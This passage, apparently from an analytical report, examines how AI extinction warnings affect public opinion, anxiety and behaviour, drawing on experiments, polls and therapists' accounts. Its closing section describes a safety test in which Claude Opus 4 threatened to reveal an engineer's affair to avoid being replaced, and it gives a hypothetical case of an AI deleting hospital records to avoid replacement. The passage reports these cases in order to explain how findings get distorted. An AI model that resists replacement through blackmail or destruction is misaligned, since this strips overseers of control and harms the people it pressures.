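Six of the table's seven estimates for immediate risks go the other way, although only one of those six is significant. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional threshold for significance, but it is hardly weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.049 would be.

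Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the drop. It had 4,800 participants rather than Study 2's 3,000, and each rated every statement instead of one of each kind. This better measurement showed a tiny, insignificant rise instead of a drop. Half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, but it seems unlikely that extinction headlines have a distracting effect only in Britain.

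Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They gave the two kinds of risk about the same score for impact, but a scale that stops at ten probably can't show how much worse an AI catastrophe would be than biased decisions and job losses.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses these experiments to argue that concern about one AI risk tends to accompany concern about others. The results fit that view, but Hoes concluded more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" distract from present problems.

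Her caution makes sense, because ratings are a weak test of whether one risk distracts people from another. A participant can rate both extinction and deepfakes a nine, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a legislative committee that spends its afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that extinction headlines make readers indifferent to present harms, but they provide little evidence about how editors and politicians divide their time. Nature's editorial was largely about governments and companies, so the experiments leave much of its argument unrefuted.

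Hoes and Gilardi's surveys also covered belief in conspiracies, belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI, feelings toward AI and willingness to sign a petition. Their article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't settle whether extinction headlines make people more gullible or more active.

### Shorter and longer warnings

The effect of a warning depends partly on how much of it people read. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in a national US survey. Some participants read one sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read one saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence, 55 percent after the frightening one, and 58 percent among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing movie robots made no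 difference.

In May 2024, researchers gave 877 Americans a mock news story of about 400 words on the risks of AI and gave 829 others a similar story on its benefits. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the risk story lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, twice as much as the benefit story raised them. It also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21.

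The story about risks also slightly reduced readers' faith that science can overcome problems without creating new ones, while the hopeful story did not change that belief. If this is typical, alarming articles about AI may slightly lower readers' confidence in science too.

The story covered ordinary risks such as surveillance, dangerous errors and students who never learn to write, so the results may not apply to warnings about extinction. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the story. People scrolling through a feed spend far less time than that on most posts, and a warning they barely read will presumably affect them less.

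An article can raise fear of extinction without predicting it. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes an experiment with 170 Americans soon after the launch of Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages to one another. Participants who read about such sites saw AI as more of an existential threat than participants who read about AI applications designed around people. Most of the difference came from heavy users of AI, but this finding is tentative because dividing 170 people by both reading group and AI use leaves few in each category.

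### An hour with a persuasive speaker

A talk, unlike a brief and anonymous headline, gives a speaker time to build a case and answer doubts. Nate Soares presented his argument for about 13 minutes at his Harvard talk in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

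Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Of about 180 people, 89 completed both surveys, choosing among seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median rose by more because people chose from ranges, and Kestin and Soares represent each range by its midpoint. The middle person's answer moved up one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

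People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard "a little" about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The average rise was 12 points in this group, 10 among those with moderate familiarity, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

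The experts may not have shifted because they had already heard the arguments and had discounted them or taken them into account. It is less likely that they started out more worried and had less room to move, since familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk. With only ten people, though, two changed minds can't establish that experts become less worried.

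The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17 to 28 percent, with the largest gains among people who had known little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and had gained clarity. But an hour with a skilled advocate can make newcomers more confident whether or not the advocate is right. The audience's estimates ended up even further from the 5 percent median that AI researchers gave in 2023, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether Soares or the researchers are right.

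The survey had no control group, such as people who heard a critic or a talk on another subject. Some of the audience may therefore have changed their answers because they were thinking about the question again, or because they felt that a higher number was expected. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have found the talk less convincing. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the change may not have lasted. The audience was also self-selected, and one of the two researchers was the speaker trying to persuade it.

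Even so, the pattern is plausible, because people who have heard little about a subject know few arguments they could use to resist a new one. If the same is true online, a viral warning will change newcomers' minds far more than the minds of people who already follow AI.

### Which warnings people find compelling

A message can change people's estimates without making them want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to move Americans to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

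Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because people can't call every message compelling, this method ranks messages well but can't show how good or bad any of them is in absolute terms. A message about extinction could persuade many people to act and still come last if the messages about jobs persuaded even more. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition.

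Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that want stronger AI policy, and they accept that extinction is a real possibility. They note that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They offer three explanations for it: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth builds, and find it hard to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. These explanations come from earlier psychological research, and the message test doesn't show which is correct.

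The explanation about death looks too strong after September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population might be unable to engage with messages about extinction, and pointed out that few people searched for "AI extinction". Ten months later, Coxon's thread reached a huge audience, so people evidently can pay attention to extinction. It is still unclear whether they will campaign about it for years, as ControlAI hopes.

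A poll from before the September warnings suggests why attention may not be enough. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction was likely included it.

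Voters who list the cost of living and health care ahead of AI may still care about AI, but it is strange to expect the end of humanity and rank it below two other problems. Many of these voters had probably given the question little thought before the pollster asked it, and a headline or a differently worded question can easily change such a shallow belief.

### How 37, 63 and 73 percent can describe the same public

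In September 2026, published figures for how many Americans feared an AI catastrophe differed widely, and two of them came from a single survey. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of this and 26 percent a moderate risk. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent none.

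The first two answers add up to 37 percent of Americans. Including "moderate" raises the total to 63 percent, and including "very small" raises it to 78 percent. All three totals are correct, but they support different headlines. The 26-point difference between the first two totals is the share who said "moderate", and it is far larger than the margin of error for a poll of this size, which is about two percentage points.

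Politico chose the larger figure. Its summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, said that 63 percent say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That wording is accurate, although by the same standard the 15 percent who saw a very small risk also think AI could do it. The risk question did not measure feelings, but Common Dreams' own headline presented the answers as fear, and the headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further.

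The figure of 73 percent comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The question was only about what "could potentially" happen, and people can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely.

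The gap between 63 and 73 percent may simply be because more people in Politico's survey didn't rate the risk. About 15 percent of them don't appear in any of the five risk categories, presumably because they weren't sure, while only about 2 percent of the people in Quinnipiac's survey gave no answer. Among the people in Politico's survey who did choose a category, 74 percent saw at least a moderate risk, almost the same as Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

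Ruth Hallam's estimate of 5 percent could make her count as frightened in one poll and relaxed in another. She would tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, but she would tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was not likely. In Politico's survey, she might call a one in twenty chance of everyone dying "significant" because of the stakes, or "very small" because it will probably not happen.

Questions about policy have the same problem. When Politico asked whether to pause or continue developing more advanced AI, 48 percent of respondents chose a pause and 31 percent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 77 percent chose something slower than the present pace: 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted to slow down. In October, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast,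 according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Someone who wants a slowdown could easily be in the majority in the last two polls but reject a pause in the first.

Agreement also depends on who is asked. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Kestin and Soares compare this with two other groups given the same wording. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 93 percent of the people who came to hear Soares agreed before he spoke.

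Despite these differences, the autumn polls all found that Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found the same ranking, along with widespread concern about jobs. These polls followed weeks of talk about extinction, so they do not support the distraction hypothesis.

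Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of the respondents to a Politico survey thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings about AI, while 26 percent considered the warnings marketing.

### Has the public become more afraid?

Polls can show a trend only if they repeat the same question, because comparing answers to different questions can produce almost any trend. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. Comparing that figure with Quinnipiac's 73 percent suggests that fear rose by 30 points in three years. But in another 2023 poll, for the AI Policy Institute, 76 percent of voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, which would suggest that fear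 has since fallen slightly.

Even with identical wording, small changes may be noise. Suppose 36 percent of people in one poll say they fear extinction, and 39 percent say so in the next. Each poll interviewed 1,000 people at random. The margin of error for the difference between two polls is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,000 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,000) = 0.042,

or about 4.2 percentage points. The rise of three points is within that margin. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in six. Each poll would need around 2,000 people before a three-point rise reached the usual standard of significance.

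Real polls need even more people, because pollsters give some answers extra weight to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 5 points for a sample of 652 Americans, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.8 points. With the same loss of precision, the two imaginary polls would need more than 3,300 people each.

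According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose 19 points, from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026. That rise is far too large to be explained by chance. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points. Among conservatives, the share fell from 45 to 44 percent, which could easily be chance.

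Alarming messages alone don't easily explain this pattern, since the views of conservatives as a group didn't change over three years of warnings. Liberals may have seen more of the warnings or had more trust in the people giving them. AI has also become a political issue. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, while President Trump argues that America should lead the race to develop AI. Some people may be adopting the view they associate with their own side. Some people may also have changed what they call themselves, so the liberals of 2026 aren't exactly the same people as the liberals of 2023.

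Other polls show a smaller divide. Among people who voted in 2024, 72 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 61 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (both totals are sums of figures in The Blaze). In each group, 17 percent thought it almost certain. CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow party lines.

### What before-and-after polls can't show

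The effect of September's warnings is hard to measure by comparing polls from before and after them, partly because opinion was already changing. The Gallup (2026) survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. That shift came before Coxon resigned.

Suppose 40 percent of people were worried about extinction in late March and 50 percent in late September. If the share had already been rising by one point each month before the warnings, and would have kept rising at that rate without them, six of the ten additional points would have appeared anyway. A pollster with only these two surveys could not know this.

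Other events happened at about the same time. Americans who answered Politico's questions in mid-September might have read Coxon's thread, but they might also have heard about the Hugging Face hack, Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, Sanders's bill or Trump's dismissal of the subject. If worry increased, a poll can't show how much each of these contributed. Some of them also led to others, because politicians and executives were partly responding to the thread.

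In a Quinnipiac University Poll taken in September, after the warnings, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, before the warnings. This is evidence against the idea that the September publicity turned Americans against AI in general. It doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, since someone can become more worried about extinction and still find AI useful at work. The warnings might also have raised the number while better products lowered it.

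Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps with part of the problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a panel some of its questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. If it interviews the panel again, researchers could see which people changed their minds, instead of comparing two different samples. They could also compare people who saw Coxon's thread with people who didn't.

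Those two groups would still differ, because people who saw the thread probably spend more time on X and follow more people who work on AI, and either difference could change their views. Researchers could show the thread to a random half of a new sample, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines, but by now many people in the other half would already know what it said. The experiment would also leave out much of what made September unusual, such as hearing the same warning from a senator, a news anchor and a friend in a single week.

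## Whether worst-case messages lead to despair

Critics fear that worst-case messages make many people lose hope. There is good evidence that the prospect of catastrophe distresses some people, because they say so themselves. The evidence that warnings commonly lead to despair is much weaker.

### What therapists saw in autumn 2026

Jenny and Justin Matthews, therapists who treat anxiety, told CBS News in September that more of their clients felt anxious about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said it now came up regularly in her work, even with clients outside the technology industry. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, according to The Week.

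Justin Matthews described how people with anticipatory anxiety, or worry about something that hasn't happened yet, can become so absorbed in it that they are no longer present with friends and family.

These reports can't show how common such distress is. People who see therapists are not typical of the public, and a therapist whose clients never mention AI is unlikely to appear in an article about AI anxiety. CBS News also cited a survey in which 55 percent of young adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but people can feel that way without needing treatment.

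The reports also cannot show what caused the distress. Suppose a therapist has ten clients with long-standing anxiety that tends to focus on whatever is in the news. In August, two talk about AI and the rest about war or money. In September, six talk about AI. The number of clients anxious about AI has tripled, but perhaps none of the ten is more anxious than before.

Boston 25 News' *Survey* reports that roughly one in four Americans name AI as a source of anxiety. The figure comes from Thriveworks, a company that provides therapy. The accompanying article covers everything from existential dread to customer service chatbots, so the figure is little evidence of how many people fear extinction.

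### People who already expect the worst

If believing in a high risk of extinction usually led to despair, despair should be easy to find among people who have held that belief for years. Six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, Hutchinson (2026) described in *Feelings about the end of the world* how she and others in the effective altruism movement felt about the danger.

One person Hutchinson knew had a couple of months of low mood and depression after AI progressed faster than expected. Another struggled to make ordinary decisions about the future because they could no longer picture what being a parent would be like. A friend who thought doom was likely and close stayed calm by telling herself "we will win". Hutchinson's own greatest fear was that her son would not reach adulthood, and she cried when she read the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*.

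The replies to her post were just as varied. One person often felt isolated and hopeless when dwelling on the danger, but felt more hopeful as part of a community working on it. The father of a two-year-old thought about global catastrophes every day but said it didn't bother him very much.

These accounts show that fear of AI catastrophe can contribute to depression, but also that people can believe for years that the risk is high without despairing. The accounts probably leave out some of the worst cases, because people who lost all hope may have left the movement or not wanted to write about their despair.

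Despair may also show in people's decisions about money. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarizes Business Insider's report on six AI safety experts, and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* adds some details. The experts' estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different outcomes and periods.

| Expert | Estimated risk from AI | Retirement plans |
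|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% for extinction within a decade | Has paid nothing in for about ten years |
| David Krueger | Over 50% for extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on planning |
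| Adam Gleave | 15% for catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Considers extinction possible | Has not changed his plans |

Yampolskiy, the expert with the highest estimate, is still saving money. He reasons that his savings will matter only if he survives, and in that case he would rather not be poor. Gleave saves more because he thinks AI could make it hard for him to earn a living.

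Because of his fears, Krueger stopped saving, chose not to have children and turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry. These are large personal sacrifices, but they don't amount to despair, because he still runs a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger. Soares also stopped saving, but he campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A survey that counted everyone who had stopped saving as hopeless would misclassify both of them.

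### What studies of AI anxiety measure

Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, reviewed the psychiatric research and concluded that AI anxiety is not a distinct disorder. Jo treats it as a response to stress that can worsen existing problems, and divides it into five kinds: fear about humanity's future, and anxiety about keeping up with technology, losing one's job, losing control to opaque systems, and the blurring line between people and machines. Jo thinks media narratives and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen the fear about humanity's future, but notes that evidence of cause and effect is limited.

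Most of the studies questioned people only once. In one survey of 217 Romanian adults, stress about technology accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in anxiety and 10 percent of the variation in depressive symptoms. Technology may have made some of these people anxious, or anxious people may have found technology more stressful. The survey didn't ask specifically about AI anxiety.

Even the studies that measure AI anxiety mostly leave out extinction. The most widely used questionnaire covers four subjects, which *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* lists as learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its misuse and unforeseen social effects, and machines that seem human. A person could score high on all four without ever thinking about extinction, so even if high scorers also tend to be depressed, we can't infer from that whether Coxon's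 thread leads to despair.

Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, gave the questionnaire to 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, below the midpoint of 84. Because the survey came before the warnings of September 2026, researchers can use it as a baseline for a later one.

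No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown extinction warnings to a random group of people and then measured hopelessness, fatalism or changes in their life plans. Hoes and Gilardi assigned headlines at random, but their published results concern beliefs about AI's risks. Kestin and Soares found that people who heard Soares speak agreed more strongly afterward that the risk should be a global priority. This suggests most hadn't given up, although someone can call a problem urgent while privately expecting to fail.

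An ordinary experiment might also miss the harm that worries therapists most. Suppose a warning drives one viewer in 10,000 into despair. An experiment that showed it to 1,000 people would have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. If 100 million people saw the same warning online, about 10,000 would despair. Therapists could be right that they are seeing serious cases even if the average viewer is barely affected.

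### Evidence from climate change and bad news

Researchers have studied distress about other dangers, such as climate change, for longer than distress about AI. Their findings apply to AI only by analogy, partly because scientists agree far more about climate change than about AI.

The best-known survey is *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), in which Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Fifty-six percent agreed that "humanity is doomed". People who thought their government was failing to respond tended to be more distressed.

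Those numbers suggest that fear of a global danger can affect a large part of a generation. But the survey measured feelings at one time and did not compare people who had heard different messages. Some respondents may have been reacting to floods or heat they had experienced, and others to what they had read. Young people who agree that humanity is doomed have not necessarily given up, since many who say so also join protests.

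In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. This message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percent, more than any other approach. Participants could also do a tedious task with numbers to have real trees planted. None of the approaches increased the number of trees, and the gloomy message reduced it.

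People who read the gloomy message may have felt that a few trees were pointless, which would be a mild form of fatalism. Or reading it may have tired them and left them with less patience for the task. In either case, people's willingness to share a frightening message is a poor predictor of whether they will do something harder about the danger.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a smaller experiment with parents in the United States, also distinguished emotional response from action. It used personal letters written as if from a future affected by climate change. The researchers found clear limits to what the letters could achieve, even when they engaged parents emotionally.

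Experiments on bad news give the clearest evidence that exposure can cause distress. Johnston and Davey (1997) showed people 14-minute television news bulletins that were negative, neutral or positive. Those who watched the negative one became sadder and more anxious, and were more inclined to imagine the worst about their own unrelated worries. Buchanan and colleagues (2021) found that two to four minutes of COVID-19 news on social media lowered people's mood, while reading about acts of kindness during the pandemic did not.

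Viral warnings about AI probably lower some people's mood in the same way. But these experiments measured mood immediately afterward, and a short-lived bad mood isn't despair. Someone who reads such posts every night for months might react differently, but researchers can't ethically assign people to do that.

### Fear with and without something to do

Health campaigns have used fear for decades, as in warnings about smoking. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of experiments on such messages, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the direction the campaigners wanted, but the effect was modest. Roughly 61 percent of people who received the frightening message scored higher than the average person in the comparison group. If the messages had no effect, that figure would be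 50 percent.

Frightening messages that also told people how to protect themselves had about twice the effect of those that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, which counts against the idea that fear usually paralyzes people. But the experiments mostly concerned dangers that individuals can reduce themselves, and they didn't measure despair. A smoker might quit because of a frightening advertisement and still feel miserable about the cancer risk.

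The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential explanation of why efficacy matters. People who hear a warning first judge whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If they think so, they consider whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it. Those who think they could reduce the danger try to control it, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or mocking the person who raised it.

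The same warning about AI can be written with or without efficacy. Here is a version that offers none:

> Ruth Hallam, an AI researcher, estimates a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone this century. Companies are racing to build more powerful systems, and nobody has shown that they can control them.

The second version keeps every word of the first and adds two sentences:

> Hallam thinks the risk would be lower if independent experts had to test powerful systems before release. Lawmakers will vote on such a rule next month, and you can call your representative's office to give your opinion.

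The first added sentence says that an action would reduce the danger, and the second gives readers a way to support it. Neither sentence makes the danger sound smaller. Both must be true, because inventing a vote or exaggerating what the rule would achieve would give readers false hope in place of unfounded despair.

It is harder to show people that they can reduce the risk from AI than the risk from smoking. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk, while a person who calls a legislator barely affects whether a rule passes, and the rule might not work. This is why Foster found it ludicrous to follow a prediction of near-certain doom with advice to call a senator. The advice sounds more reasonable when the risk is 5 percent, the rule is specific and many other people are calling too. A speaker who thinks that no available policy would help can't honestly give even this version of the advice.

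### Other explanations for the distress

People who give these warnings can reply that some distress is appropriate. Hutchinson recalled how upset she was when a friend's spouse had a condition with a 1 percent chance of being fatal. She was not confident that humanity had even a 99 percent chance of surviving the arrival of transformative AI. It is normal to be upset by a 1 percent risk to one person, so it would be strange to feel nothing about a similar risk to everyone.

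Jo advises clinicians to distinguish realistic concern from fear that is persistently out of proportion to the threat. This is difficult with AI because experts' estimates of the threat differ several hundredfold. A therapist can still ask whether the client is sleeping, working and seeing friends, because someone who has stopped doing these things needs help however likely extinction is.

Much of the distress may also have little to do with extinction. Infobae, summarizing a Washington Post article, reports that job loss is the most common specific fear about AI. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Post that losing a job can mean losing one's purpose. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's annual AI Index, said most of the distress was about things that felt more real in the present. Justin Matthews thought much of what he saw came from uncertainty about the job market.

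Interviews with students show how the fear of extinction and the fear of becoming useless can merge. In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, one student said "We are doomed" and described deep despair, then asked what would be left to do if AI could do everything better. Another thought that people were losing their skills and motivation and that this might be "the end for humanity". These students sound as hopeless as anyone who has read about extinction, but they were talking about becoming useless, so fewer warnings about extinction might not have helped them.

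Fear of losing a job can't explain all AI anxiety, though, because retired people were among the most anxious about AI in the German survey. Jo suggests that older people may be less familiar with the technology and less confident about using it.

The events of September 2026 also suggest that frightened people often look for something to do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic", but the people in the Wall Street Journal's account, which Hindustan Times republished, mostly asked questions and sought information. Soares's publisher told him he had sold more books in one day than he usually sold in a week. Individuals, including one who gave $40,000, donated to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Staff at a company that sells software to medical device makers decided to review all their risk-management systems.

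This fits decades of research on disasters. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke explained that people caught in fires, earthquakes and similar emergencies rarely stampede or turn on one another, and often help strangers. Officials are therefore usually wrong to withhold a warning for fear of mass panic. But a fire is sudden and people can often escape it, while fear of AI can last for years. The absence of panic also doesn't rule out despair, because people who have lost hope may withdraw unnoticed.

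Acting on a fear may relieve it, as the reply to Hutchinson's post suggests. Hope could also be what leads people to act, since hopeful people find it easier to volunteer or campaign. People who work on the problem all day also have to keep thinking about it, and one reply to Hutchinson called for dedicated counseling for them.

### Advice for frightened people

Therapists agree most on limiting exposure. Jenny Matthews told CBS News that people should pay attention to how much content about AI they consume, because it is possible to stay informed without letting the subject decide how they live. Jo's advice is more specific:

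- Choose a few reliable sources and set a limit on how long to spend checking them.
- Avoid repeated searches before bed or when already anxious.
- Set aside time away from screens for exercise, reading or seeing people.

Jo explains that anxious people often search for more information to feel better, then find more catastrophic news and feel worse. This can easily happen with p(doom). Someone who finds an estimate of 70 percent may look for a lower one, find 0.4 percent, and then start searching again because the two can't both be right. More searching won't resolve the difference, because experts still disagree.

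Wright recommends learning about AI and trying a free chatbot, and Jo suggests using AI gradually for simple tasks such as organizing a schedule. This may well help someone who fears being left behind at work. It seems less useful against fear of extinction, because seeing an AI summarize a document well gives little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. It might make that fear worse by showing how capable AI has become.

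Jo also suggests an exercise that doesn't require deciding whether the danger is real. A person who thinks "I will fail because of AI" can practice restating it as "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI", which puts some distance between the person and the thought. They then ask what would be worth doing today even while anxious. Hutchinson reached a similar view without a therapist, writing that her duty was to help improve the world and that she did not also have to feel all of its sadness.

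Jenny Matthews suggests that when anxiety causes chest tightness or trouble breathing, people name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. Anyone having suicidal thoughts should contact a doctor or crisis line right away.

Researchers have hardly tested any of this advice on fear of AI. Jo acknowledges that few studies have tested treatments for it, so therapists mostly borrow methods that help with other kinds of anxiety. Limiting late-night searches is still worth trying because it takes little effort and is unlikely to hurt anyone.

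### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence is a separate question because it is far rarer than distress and almost the opposite of despair. A person who attacks someone to prevent extinction presumably believes the attack will make a difference.

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate on fire. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. According to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), the federal complaint alleges that he traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. Prosecutors also say he went to OpenAI's headquarters and told guards he wanted to burn it down and kill everyone inside. He faces federal and local charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

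Fear of extinction is prominent in the evidence against the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, he wrote about "our impending extinction". According to Abrams, he told journalists making a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. Local News Matters' *Suspect in attack on Sam Altman's home faces arson, attempted murder charges* (2026) describes a document titled "Your Last Warning" that officers said they found on him. It allegedly advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses.

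His lawyer gives a different explanation. She said at a hearing on July 8 that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were also examining whether he had help, and wanted to identify a young woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

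Abrams, who argues that apocalyptic rhetoric may encourage violence, says the accused man attacked because of his belief about extinction. If the allegations are true, that belief probably influenced his choice of target. It is much harder to say whether he would have hurt someone anyway. Psychosis can make a person act on fears that others merely hold, and without warnings about AI, his fears might have settled on something else or stayed harmless. We can't tell from one case which would have happened.

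Abrams's only other example of violence linked to fear of AI is the Zizians, a cult-like group connected to six deaths. Tens of millions of Americans see a serious risk of extinction from AI, so that belief is a very poor predictor of violence. But even a rare effect could matter when a message reaches a hundred million people.

Researchers could learn more by counting threats and attacks against AI companies before and after September 2026, when the warnings suddenly reached a much larger audience. They would have to account for nervous companies reporting more threats, and for anger about jobs and data centers growing at the same time.

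## How accurate findings turn into false claims

Many frightening stories about AI begin with real research. A writer summarizing the paper leaves out a few words or changes a verb, and readers come to believe something the researchers never found.

Suppose Ruth Hallam tests an AI system in a simulated hospital. The system reads a message saying that the hospital will replace it, and Hallam lets it choose only between accepting this and deleting the patient records. It deletes them in three of ten runs. She writes that future systems could do the same in a real hospital. Four small changes are enough to make her finding misleading.

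| Change | Popular version |
|---|---|
| A test becomes a real event | "AI deletes hospital's patient records" |
| A condition disappears | "AI deletes patient records 30 percent of the time" |
| A possibility becomes a prediction | "AI will delete your medical records" |
| One person's view becomes that of experts | "Experts agree that AI could delete medical records" |

### The blackmail experiment

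All four changes happened to one of the best-known AI experiments of 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report, or system card. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

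The model often threatened to reveal the affair, but the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explains that this happened when its only choices were blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

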